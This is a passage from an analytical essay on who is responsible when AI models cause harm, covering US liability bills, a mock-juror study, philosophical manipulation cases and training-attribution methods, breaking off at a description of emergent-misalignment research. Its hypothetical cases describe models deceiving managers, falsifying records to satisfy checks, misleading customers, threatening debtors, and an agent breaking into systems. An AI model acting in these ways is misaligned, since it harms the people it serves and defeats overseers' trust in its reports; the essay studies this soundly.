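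The AI LEAD Act, a US federal proposal from 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds on which victims and attorneys general could sue. A developer would be liable for unreasonably dangerous or defective products even if it had used "all possible care", according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The only exception to this strict liability is for harm caused by a substantial modification of the system, and a deployer that makes such a modification may be liable as a developer. The proposal would therefore make the debt-collection firm in the retraining case liable for the version it produced.

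A developer facing such a claim gains nothing from proving that it did not intend the harm, and little from having tested carefully, but it can still argue that the product was not defective. In the surprise case, a court would have to decide whether a model is defective because it deceives people in one rare situation, given that no product is safe in every conceivable use. That question is about the model's dispositions, and the evidence about training would bear on it directly. But finding the model defective would not make the deception the developer's act. The usual reasons for strict liability do not depend on whose act it was, either. Nguyen and colleagues quote an American judge, Roger Traynor, who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public, which would be just as true of a manufacturer that had done nothing wrong.

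### Crimes that nobody commits

The autonomy defence works best in criminal law, where the lack of intention can be decisive. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without authorisation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that hacking law is badly equipped for autonomous agents for this reason, although Ohm does not think their actions are independent of their creators. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the same point to Bloomberg, warning that agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

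Existing law does reach a developer that wants the access. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit by a large online marketplace against the developer of an AI browser agent. The marketplace alleged that the agent had entered password-protected parts of its site through customers' accounts while disguised as a human visitor. A district court found that the marketplace was likely to succeed under the hacking statute and ordered the access to stop, though the order is on hold during an appeal. That agent was built to browse sites for customers, whereas in an incident like the Medicare breach, OpenAI can say that it wanted research on medical spending and did not intend the break-in.

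Weil's warning combines two situations that call for different responses. If a company recklessly releases an agent that hacks, somebody is plainly to blame, and the law merely lacks a suitable offence, which legislators can create. If the company took every reasonable precaution, it is much less clear that anyone should go to prison. A human who did the same thing would have committed a crime because they would have had a guilty mind, and whether the model had anything comparable is a separate and harder question. The victims may still deserve compensation, but that is a matter for civil liability.

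American politicians disagree about whether to change the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules would. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the position of Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026), which is not yet law.

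The bill would amend the hacking statute to impose criminal and civil liability. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

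The standard of fault for developers is close to negligence, which is unusually low for a serious crime. The bill would deny developers the protection that people who carelessly help an offender normally have, but developers have little claim to that protection if a model is not a responsible agent. The developer's offence would also be largely its own failure to provide safeguards, like the "failure to prevent" offence that the Australian review suggested. A conviction would establish that the company had been careless about hacking, not that it had hacked anyone.

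Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposes a stricter rule for civil claims. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (7 October 2026). Stanciuc says the bill would make a developer responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls the bill draft legislation. The SAFE AI Act is also only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a developer could not avoid liability simply by proving that it had not intended the act.

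Someone who fell ill from the contaminated goods in the surprise case could probably recover from the developer under the CLAIM Act's standard. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not apply, because nobody hacked anything. For the same reason, it would not cover the lie about the warranty, the false entries or the threat of arrest, so it leaves most of what a model might do wrong to other laws.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by the most powerful systems. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the records of design, training and safety decisions, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. The first argument applies to the shortcut case, where an outsider would see only the false entries. But if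 victims don't have to prove negligence, a court has less reason to seek evidence of how the developer trained the model, and anyone who wants to know whose act it was will still need that evidence.

### Where jurors put the system's fault

Banning a defence stops lawyers from arguing it, but jurors may still think of it themselves. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories about accidental harm. In one, scammers fake a kidnapping with a cloned voice. In another, an AI system deletes business files that the victim had not backed up. The other two concern a harmful weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

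Participants first learned that legal fault is a lack of reasonable care that causes a foreseeable harm. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it, and the system. Next, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one of them. They did so more often when the deploying company had contributed to the harm. The system received some fault in 37.1% of the answers about the deleted files and 15.6% of those about the kidnapping. Whether participants faulted the system was barely related to how far they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel. Some faulted the system because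 they saw it as independent. One gave it 65% for deleting the files and nothing separate to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave it 35% while insisting that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

Three participants initially divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. When they could no longer assign fault to the system, the first participant moved its 15% to the company, which then had 55%. The second raised the remaining shares proportionally, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

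The researchers use "blame leakage" to mean that the system's fault goes to someone other than the company. If the company should take over all of the system's fault, as an employer takes over an employee's, fault leaked in 71 of 97 answers, or 73%. It went to the victim in 23 of these, to the user in 31 and to both in 17. If the system's fault should instead be divided among the remaining parties in proportion to their original shares, a party that began with s percent of the fault should end with 100s / (100 − a) percent, where a is the system's original percentage. By that measure, fault leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. The second figure is better evidence of bias against victims and users, because the first assumes that the company should absorb all of the system's fault, which people dispute.

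Leakage can cost victims money. In most American states, a court reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, so for a loss of $100,000, the third participant's revision would have cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000. A few states still deny compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault. California's ban does not prevent this, because it expressly permits evidence about other people's fault, such as a person's failure to make a backup. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable, which would help a victim when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

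The experiment is less informative about developers. It treated the company that deployed the system as a single party and left any division between deployer and developer to their contracts. The participants also answered alone, whereas jurors deliberate. And they were assigning fault for accidents, which is different from deciding who acted, since someone may think that a system deleted the files but that the company that allowed it to is entirely at fault.

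### Liability without authorship

Under California's ban on this defence, a company cannot avoid liability merely by pointing to its system's autonomy, but the ban does not establish that the company did what the system did. Legislators who thought of models as machinery could have passed the same law as legislators who believed that a model's acts were its own and wanted someone with money to answer for them.

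The ban is so broad that it is a particularly poor guide to who authored an act. In the retraining case, both the original developer and the debt-collection firm lose the defence, although the threat of arrest is at most the firm's act. If the bank in the shortcut case sued the customer whose records the model falsified, the customer would also lose the defence, despite having neither taken part in the falsification nor known about it. If losing the defence made someone an author, the customer would be as much the author of the false entries as the company whose reward trained the model to cheat.

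A defendant's victory would not show that the system acted on its own either. The developer in the surprise case might persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen the deception, and the court would then find it not liable in negligence. The court could reach that finding whether the model deceived the managers in the full sense in which a person might have, or produced two false messages without anyone having lied.

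## Manufactured dispositions and those who make them

Courts can make a company pay for a harm without deciding whose act it was. Moral philosophers have long discussed cases closer to what a developer does, in which someone designs or alters an imaginary person to act in a certain way. Such a person has a manufactured disposition, meaning one that someone else gave an agent, deliberately or carelessly.

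Most of this literature asks whether an agent is excused because someone designed it. It is a separate question whether the agent's acts are also the designer's. Suppose a cult leader raises a boy to hate outsiders, and at thirty he burns down a neighbour's house. If the leader died before the fire and had expected him only to be rude to outsiders, one might think that the man's upbringing excuses him but that the leader did not burn the house. If the leader had instead planned the fire for years, one might think that the man is fully to blame and that the leader burned the house too.

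### Diana, Ernie and Professor Plum

The designed people come from a debate about determinism, the theory that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists believe that people could act freely and be morally responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this.

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes a famous example from a 2006 book by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with a particular structure will grow into a man, Ernie, who will decide after rational deliberation to do something that brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman named Mary. Thirty years later, Ernie is sane, well informed and self-controlled, nobody is coercing him, and he does what Diana planned. Mele's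 argument runs:

1. Because of the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

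To defend the claim that there is no difference, Mele imagines another universe in which blind natural forces produce the same zygote at the same moment. The Ernie in that universe lives exactly the same life, and neither Ernie had any say in what produced him. Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible.

Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion by smaller steps in his four-case argument, which Buckareff (2025) sets out in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In all four cases, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility, such as being able to respond to reasons.

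- In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee the murder.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not manipulate him directly.
- In Case 3, strict training at home and in his community made him selfish.
- In Case 4, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

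Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He finds no difference between successive cases that could explain why Plum would become responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.

### Design from the start and later tampering

Diana acts before Ernie exists, whereas the neuroscientists in Case 1 interfere with a grown man. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, illustrate this later kind of interference with another of Mele's characters, Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing and who, years ago, freely set out to become wholehearted about his cruelty. Sally wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, judges that this fits her values, and kills him that afternoon. Many people think that Chuck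 is responsible for the murder he commits but that Sally is not responsible for hers.

A common explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacity to assess and revise her own values. That explanation cannot excuse Ernie, because he had no such capacity for Diana to bypass.

Training can resemble either situation. A developer that builds a model from scratch is more like Diana. A company that fine-tunes someone else's finished model is more like the psychologists, since the model already had settled tendencies. The comparison with Sally is imperfect because it is unclear whether a model has values of its own to override, but it does help identify who produced a disposition. If Sally was gentle on Monday and murderous on Tuesday, we would ask who changed her overnight, and would not blame her parents.

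### Does the maker's plan matter?

Fischer argues that Diana's plan has no bearing on Ernie's responsibility. In his first example, an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie despite using contraception. Thirty years later, Ernie does something that meets the compatibilist conditions for acting freely. Fischer then varies the couple's intentions. In one version they want a baby, in the next they also have detailed hopes for him, and in the last they conceive him at that precise moment because they believe it will lead him to perform that act. None of these changes seems to affect Ernie's responsibility, and Fischer sees no reason why replacing the couple with Diana should. In two further versions, Mary gets her zygote at a fertility centre, from a robot with no conscious states in one and from Diana in the other. Fischer thinks Ernie can be fully responsible in both.

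He does not claim to have refuted people who start with Diana and come to doubt that ordinary people are responsible. He calls the result a "dialectical stalemate", since the argument gives us no reason to start from one story rather than the other. In a later article, *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), he agrees with Mele that responsibility depends partly on an agent's history, but still thinks compatibilists can answer the zygote argument.

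Fischer adds to the parents' intentions from one story to the next without changing anything about Ernie, but the additions do affect the parents' own responsibility. If Ernie's act is a murder, the couple who used contraception did nothing wrong, while the couple who conceived a child in order to have someone killed arranged a killing. A maker's distant intentions may therefore determine whether the maker is responsible, even if they are irrelevant to whether the made agent is.

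Robyn Repko Waller disagrees with Fischer about Ernie. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, quote Waller's principle that an agent deserves less blame or praise for an act if three conditions hold: someone else effectively intends the agent to do it (which means at least that the intended act occurs), that person brings it about by intervening, and the agent did not deliberately get that person to intend it. Because of the third condition, the principle doesn't reduce the blame of a man who pays a hypnotist to give him the nerve to rob a bank. De Marco and Cyr object that the principle is too broad. If a friend suggests that Carl eat a snack and he does, Carl meets the same conditions as Ernie, and the principle doesn't account for how much greater Diana's influence was.

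The same objection applies if we use the principle to decide what belongs to the maker. Carl's friend wanted him to eat the snack and got him to do so, but the friend did not eat it. Diana differs from the friend because she chose the character with which Ernie decides. She also differs from Stringer, who told Omar a truth and relied on the vengeful feelings Omar already had. Someone else's free choice normally separates an earlier party from the result, but that separation is hard to accept when the earlier party designed the chooser to make that choice.

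Buckareff argues that Plum does not even act intentionally in Case 1. The argument draws on Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he intended, but the movement is not his intentional action, because how his body moves is up to the neurophysiologist and the causal chain passes through that other agent's intentional act. In Case 1, Plum likewise intends to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists make it up for him. An implanted device would also prevent Plum from acting intentionally if it enforced its designer's wishes, but not if it merely helped him carry out his own.

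This reply covers a deployer that steers a model's internal computation halfway through an answer, or rewrites the answer before the customer sees it. The answer the customer sees is then the deployer's statement, whatever the model would otherwise have written. The reply does not cover Ernie, because Diana isn't intervening when he deliberates, or, for the same reason, a model whose developer finished training it months ago.

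Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If determinism alone makes him unfree, the argument assumes its conclusion. If Diana's manipulation plays any part, the conclusion about ordinary people does not follow, since nobody manipulated them. Kearns supports this with other versions of the story, all set in a deterministic universe. In one, Diana miscalculates, and Ernie leads a life nothing like the one she planned. In another, she makes no plan and does not predict what he will do. In others, Ernie finds out about her and either follows her plan out of gratitude or rebels and lives entirely differently. Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would call him unfree in these stories.

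These versions of the case are even more useful for judging Diana. She made Ernie in all of them, so if making an agent were enough to make her responsible for its acts as her own, everything he did would be her act. But when Ernie defies her, nobody would say that she did what he did. If she miscalculated, she might be at fault for taking a chance with other people's lives, but the life he led would not be her act. What Ernie does is Diana's act only if it matches what she was trying to bring about, much as the nurse's dose was the poisoner's act because he had arranged for her to give it.

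Philosophers disagree about whether the maker also needs reliable control. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias identify the source of an act with whatever earlier factor has the strongest and most stable causal relation to it. They think the source of Ernie's act is Diana's decision, not his own, because he would have acted differently if she had wanted him to, and she has allowed for every possible disturbance. De Marco and Cyr reply with a novice neurosurgeon who tries to turn a gentle woman, Nelida, into a killer. He succeeds by pure luck, and she kills her neighbour. Most of his later patients die on the operating table, and the effects on survivors include an obsession with petting penguins. Nelida's own decision predicts the murder much better than his does, yet De Marco and Cyr suspect that people who excuse Sally will excuse Nelida too.

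A poor shot who means to kill someone and happens to hit him has still killed him. Similarly, a developer that sets out to make a deceptive model and succeeds cannot defend itself by showing that its methods usually fail.

### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

Assigning a model some responsibility for a harm need not reduce its developer's share, though people often reason as if it must. The mock jurors had to reason this way because they were required to divide 100% of the fault. Suppose two arsonists, acting separately, set fire to opposite ends of a barn, and either fire would have destroyed it. Neither is only half responsible. If we learned that the second fire had never caught, the first arsonist would be no guiltier than before. Compensation is different, because the farmer lost one barn and should be paid for it only once.

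Manipulation stories give another reason to reject the fixed sum. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as gentle as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm changed her brain overnight, much as Sally's had been changed. Many people think Natalie is not responsible for the murder she then commits, yet her responsibility could not have passed to anyone else. The maker's responsibility and the made agent's may still vary together. A hypnotist who leaves a man unable to consider any reason against an act gains control over the act as the man loses it. But the man is less responsible because of his state, and he would be just as excusable if a fever had caused it.

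Ordinary judgments about blame are more complicated. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), asked 78 people in the United States, recruited online, to read about a government that destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. Hungry workers then raid a village, stealing food and killing people. In one version, the government causes the shortage on purpose so that the workers will attack. In the other, it does the same damage by mistake and feels terrible. The workers do not know about the plan in either version. Participants rated how far they agreed that each party should be blamed:

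| | Raid intended by the government | Shortage caused by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the government | 6.27 | 5.05 |
| Blame for the workers | 4.35 | 5.32 |

A second experiment, with 334 people, suggests that the workers can get less blame without the government getting more, and that blame is therefore not a fixed sum divided between them. This time the government always plotted an attack on one particular village, and the workers attacked either that village or a different one. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked the other. Blame for the government hardly changed, at 6.05 and 6.01.

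Phillips and Shaw then tested the fixed-sum explanation directly, with 189 people and four stories. The lower blame for manipulated people was statistically explained by how far participants thought the manipulator had made those people act, not by how wrongly participants thought the manipulator had behaved. An experiment with 405 people produced the same pattern.

The effects are modest, and De Marco and Cyr point out that nobody in these stories changes radically in character. The government changed the workers' circumstances, not their dispositions, so the results apply to training only by analogy. The finding most relevant to developers is that participants blamed the government just as heavily when its scheme led to an attack on the wrong village. A maker with a harmful aim may not gain much sympathy by showing that the harm took an unplanned form. Phillips and Shaw also cite earlier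 studies in which people blamed someone less for acting selfishly through an intermediary, even one chosen for that purpose. Public opinion may therefore be too lenient towards a company that acts through a model.

### Parents, armies and patterns of conduct

Diana aims at a single event, whereas a developer aims at a general pattern of conduct, such as answering politely, passing tests or, in the sales case, misleading customers. The developer does not know which customer will ask what, or when. Parents and armies also shape how people behave without foreseeing their particular acts.

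If a mother brings up her son to be honest, and he later reports his employer's fraud, she deserves some credit, but she did not report the fraud. She was one influence among many, and he could have come to reject what she taught him. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) describes a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he has a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. But when a father trains his six-year-old to pick pockets, with a sweet for every wallet, the child has had no chance to develop values of his own, and the father is stealing through him even if the father never learns whose wallets they are.

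Armies train adults, but more intensively than most parents train children. Suppose an army drills its recruits to shoot at any figure that appears suddenly, until they do it without thinking. One of them, later guarding a checkpoint, shoots a civilian who steps out from behind a lorry. Nobody in the army foresaw this death, but the army produced the reflex on purpose and put the soldier where it was likely to be triggered. The death is therefore largely the army's doing, whatever blame the soldier also deserves. If the same soldier robs a jeweller's while on leave, the robbery does not come from the drill. An act belongs to a trainer only if it comes from a disposition the trainer gave, and only under descriptions that fit what the trainer wanted or recklessly risked.

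Training a model is more like the drill than like bringing up a child. Gideon Yaffe, as De Marco and Cyr report, compares a child whom someone confines to a dark room for years to make him docile with a child who suffers the same confinement by misfortune. If the first child began to develop differently, the person confining him would notice and put him back on course, but no one would do this to the second. Yaffe says that for the first child "fewer lives are available". Developers likewise test a model and train it again when they find conduct they don't want. They have much less control than Diana, since they cannot deduce what the model will do, but much more than parents, who cannot run a child through thousands of situations and adjust him between them.

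The control does not have to last until the act. De Marco and Cyr observe that if Diana died as soon as she had made the zygote, Ernie's situation would seem no different.

Some philosophers would still say that a developer knows too little. Deery and Nahmias argue in a later article that a manipulator must be able to predict the outcome perfectly even to form the relevant intention. De Marco and Cyr answer that people carry out long-term intentions all the time without perfect foresight. Someone who sets a spring-gun does not need perfect foresight either.

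A developer who aims at a pattern of conduct is, in one respect, more closely connected to each act than Diana is to Ernie's. Her plan might depend on a rare coincidence of circumstances that leads an otherwise gentle man to do one terrible thing. But the assistant in the sales case would still have misled the customer if she had asked about frost instead of water, or had come a week later, because the developer had made misleading customers the assistant's usual way of selling.

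### What makers owe

If a maker deliberately gives an agent a harmful disposition, the maker owes the victims whatever it would have owed for doing the harm itself. The maker must also remove the disposition, since otherwise the agent will go on to harm others.

A careless maker did not choose the agent's harmful acts, so a victim who tells the maker "you lied to me" may be mistaken. But the victim can fairly complain that the maker released the agent without proper care. The maker owes compensation for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and a warning to anyone who still relies on the agent. A developer that tests thoroughly may still have been careless in choosing the training method, and extensive tests for rudeness do not count as taking care to prevent cheating.

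A careful maker deserves no blame for a disposition it could not reasonably have discovered, but its position still differs from a bystander's. A breeder of guide dogs may take every sensible precaution and still produce a dog that bolts at a certain kind of siren. She did nothing wrong, but once she learns of the problem, she should tell the owners of the dog's littermates, because she knows where those dogs are and has reason to think they might bolt too.

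A developer's obligations also grow when it learns of a fault. It usually understands its model better than anyone else, and every copy has the same disposition. If it does nothing, it will have knowingly risked the next harm of that kind, even though the weights have not changed since their release.

### An engineered history

Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's ideas to argue that robots cannot be morally responsible. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could one day give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values, but they argue that it still would not be responsible because of how it got them. In one of Mele's examples, Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day, and her colleague Beth has good reasons for preferring a more varied life. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values. On reflection, Beth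 now endorses working long hours, just as Ann does, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous.

A robot has no earlier values for anyone to erase, so Hakli and Mäkelä also rely on Mele's account of compelled attitudes. On his account, an agent does not hold a value authentically if it cannot shed that value and did not itself arrange to have it. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that engineers must give a robot at least one such value, because otherwise it would have no motivation to learn or act. They suggest that the reward function in reinforcement learning is such a value. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats their argument and also considers whether people and robots could together form a responsible group.

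Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, replies that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, including Fischer's, since Fischer thinks that Ernie can be responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument also has an internal difficulty. They say that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent, but human beings cannot shed their aversion to pain and did not arrange to have it. If evolution can compel attitudes, people seem to be in the same position as robots. Otherwise, Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain why an engineer can compel them. They answer that the kind of influence matters and that programming is closer to brainwashing than to normal development, but their opponents dispute exactly this.

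The reward function is also a poor example for current language models. A released model normally no longer receives rewards, and it may not want any. A woman whose teacher praised her neat handwriting may still write neatly without hoping for praise. The argument would be stronger if it were based on the dispositions that training leaves behind, which a model usually cannot remove by itself.

Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, it follows only that the robot is not to blame. Hakli has argued in a talk that AI research can be responsible although AI agents cannot, but being capable of responsibility does not make people responsible for everything their creations do. Suppose Beth, in her new enthusiasm for work, steals a colleague's idea. The dean wronged Beth by brainwashing her, and the brainwashing contributed to the theft. But if he only wanted her to work longer hours, he did not steal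 the idea, even if the brainwashing excuses her completely.

### Judging the makers in the four cases

The developer in the sales case wanted the assistant to mislead customers routinely, trained it to do so, and used it where this would bring in money. The developer is like the pickpocket's father, and the lie about the warranty is the developer's act. Even if the model were a responsible agent, as Fischer thinks Ernie can be, the developer would be an unusual accomplice, because it designed the agent that lied as well as encouraging the lie.

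The shortcut case resembles a variation on Sally's story by De Marco and Cyr. Another neighbour, Henry, sees her disposing of George's body, and she kills him too, because she has become someone who leaves no witnesses. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this second murder, but it came from the character they gave her. Similarly, the false entries came from the model's tendency to satisfy a check without doing the work, which the developer's reward had produced. Unlike the psychologists, the developer did not want to create such a disposition, but did so carelessly or recklessly. The earlier verdict therefore stands that the damage to the records may be the developer's act, but the falsifying is not. The developer owes the customer compensation and should warn everyone else who uses the model.

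In the surprise case, the developer is like the Diana who miscalculates, except that it took great care and was trying to prevent deception. De Marco and Cyr mention manipulators who want their subject to bake a neighbour a pie and accidentally turn her into a murderer. Those manipulators had already done wrong before the accident, because they had no right to rewrite anyone's values, whereas the developer did nothing wrong in training its model. When the model deceives the two managers, that is not the developer's act. The developer should still find out what happened, tell other customers and try to correct the model. If it ignores the report and another warehouse has the same trouble a year later, it will have knowingly risked that harm.

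The retraining case involves later tampering. The debt-collection firm corresponds to the psychologists, and the original developer to whoever brought Sally up to be kind. If the firm wanted a model that threatens people, the threat of arrest is the firm's act. The comparison is slightly too generous to the original developer, because Sally's parents did not leave her where any stranger could rewrite her character, while the developer published the weights knowing that strangers could retrain them. If publishing them was careless, the developer is to blame for doing so.

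## Tracing conduct back to training choices

The facts of the four constructed cases are given, so nobody has to prove, for example, that the model in the shortcut case falsifies records because a reward taught it to cheat. Investigators of a real incident start with a harmful output and a set of weights that no one can read like a program. If the developer cooperates, they may also have its training records. They have to work out which training choices led to the output and what the developer knew when it made them.

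### Dependence, foreseeability and alternatives

A harmful act depends on a training choice if the act would not have happened without the choice. Nearly every choice a developer makes passes this test. A language model could not write a sentence without pretraining, so each lie it tells depends on the decision to pretrain it, and on the decisions to buy chips and hire engineers. In the retraining case, the threat of arrest depends on both the original developer's training and the debt-collection firm's.

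Intent and foreseeability also matter. A developer intended an act if it made the training choice in order to produce acts of that kind. An act was foreseeable if a reasonably careful developer, using the evidence available at the time, would have seen a real risk of such acts. As in the surprise case, both judgments depend on how broadly one describes the act.

An act was avoidable if a feasible alternative to the training choice would have prevented it. The developer must have been able to know of the alternative and adopt it at reasonable cost, while still achieving any legitimate purpose of the training. Abandoning a model would prevent all its harms, but that is a feasible alternative only if the model is so dangerous that nobody should release it.

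The fact that a model's conduct depended on its training cannot settle whether that conduct counts as the developer's act, because this is true in both the surprise case and the sales case. In the surprise case, the deception of the two managers depended on the careful developer's training. One more test might have exposed the weakness, but nobody had reason to run it. In the sales case, the lie counts as the developer's act because the developer intended customers to be misled. The developer would not be excused even if an honest reward would also have produced the occasional lie.

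Avoidability matters most when a developer foresaw a harm without wanting it. Suppose every known way of training a capable coding model leaves some tendency to cheat. Then the developer in the shortcut case could not have removed the tendency by choosing a different reward. It could still have warned customers or kept the model away from financial records, and an investigator should examine those choices.

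### Measuring the effect of a stage

Dependence is at least something that researchers can try to measure. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model's behaviour would have differed if the developer had left out one stage of training. They define the effect of a stage S as:

τ = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S))

Here x is an input and θ_K denotes the model's weights after the last training step, K. The weights θ_K(0_S) are those the model would have had if the developer had skipped every update in stage S and carried out the others. The function γ scores the behaviour of interest, for instance by the probability the model gives a certain answer. A positive τ means stage S raised the score.

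Zhang and colleagues estimate θ_K(0_S), because finding it directly would mean training the model again without the stage, which could be very expensive for a large model. They record how far each update moved the weights, calculate how later updates would have amplified or damped that movement, and convert the result into a change in the score. They then add up the effects of a stage's steps to estimate the effect of the whole stage.

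The estimates of each training stage's effect were checked on small models by retraining them with stages left out. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the estimates had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the retraining results, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a language model that detects toxic comments, trained in three stages, the correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. They were lower for a model that classifies photographs of celebrities, at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84.

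The method can also identify which parts of training caused an unwanted behavior. Models that detect toxic comments tend to rely on words for race, gender and religion, because those words often appear in toxic comments. Zhang and colleagues divided the training of one such model into ten stages and estimated that eight had strengthened this reliance and two had weakened it. The reliance fell when they retrained the model without the three worst stages, and rose when they instead left out the two helpful ones.

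Early training stages are the hardest to assess, because the possible error grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow. The method also performed poorly when the researchers scattered poisoned examples evenly through the training data, since every batch was then similar to the others. It is not yet known whether the method will work on the largest models, and it needs detailed records that only the developer has.

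Despite the paper's title, τ measures dependence, not blame, and its formula has no term for what anyone knew. It also compares including a stage with omitting it, whereas developers usually choose between versions of a stage. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as "definitive evidence of individual fault", partly because a stage may reflect many earlier decisions about data and infrastructure.

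### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model in three stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on sample conversations, and reinforcement learning on customers' ratings. The finished model gives harmful replies to 12% of 1,000 test questions. The company repeats the training without the ratings stage, and the figure falls to 2%. The ratings stage therefore raised the rate of harmful replies by 10 percentage points.

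If leaving out the ratings stage never turns a harmless reply into a harmful one, then 100 of the 120 harmful replies depended on that stage and the other 20 did not. The odds are then five to one that a harmful reply picked at random depended on it. These figures don't show whether the company wanted harmful replies, ignored a warning about them or had no idea they might occur.

The fall to 2% also overstates what the company could have avoided, because without any ratings stage the model might be too clumsy to sell. Suppose the company could instead have rewarded the model when a trained reviewer confirmed that it had solved the customer's problem, and that this would have produced harmful replies 3% of the time. The avoidable part is then the difference between 12% and 3%.

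Now change the example so that the sample conversations are as bad an influence as the ratings, and either stage is enough to produce the full rate of harm:

| Training | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Both stages | 12% |
| Without the ratings stage | 12% |
| Without the sample conversations | 12% |
| Without either | 2% |

The formula gives each stage an effect of zero, although together they have an effect of 10 points. An investigator who removed one stage at a time would conclude that neither caused the harm. If two different companies had run the stages, each could truthfully say that the harm would have happened without it, like the two arsonists at opposite ends of the barn. The test of causation that Porter and colleagues use avoids this problem. Under that test, a stage is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the result, as both stages were.

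Applying the formula to the two stages as a single unit gives 10 points. But the quick estimate might still miss the effect, because it adds up the effects of individual steps, and here removing either stage alone changes nothing.

In the opposite pattern, the extra harm arises only when both stages are present, so removing either one cuts the rate from 12% to 2%. Each stage then has an effect of 10 points, and the two effects add up to 20 points, although there are only 10 to explain. The effects are therefore not shares of the harm, and a court or company would be wrong to divide blame in proportion to them.

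### Narrow training and broad misconduct

A developer may know exactly what it is teaching a model and still be wrong about what the model will learn. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The examples did not concern politics, health or the future of humanity.

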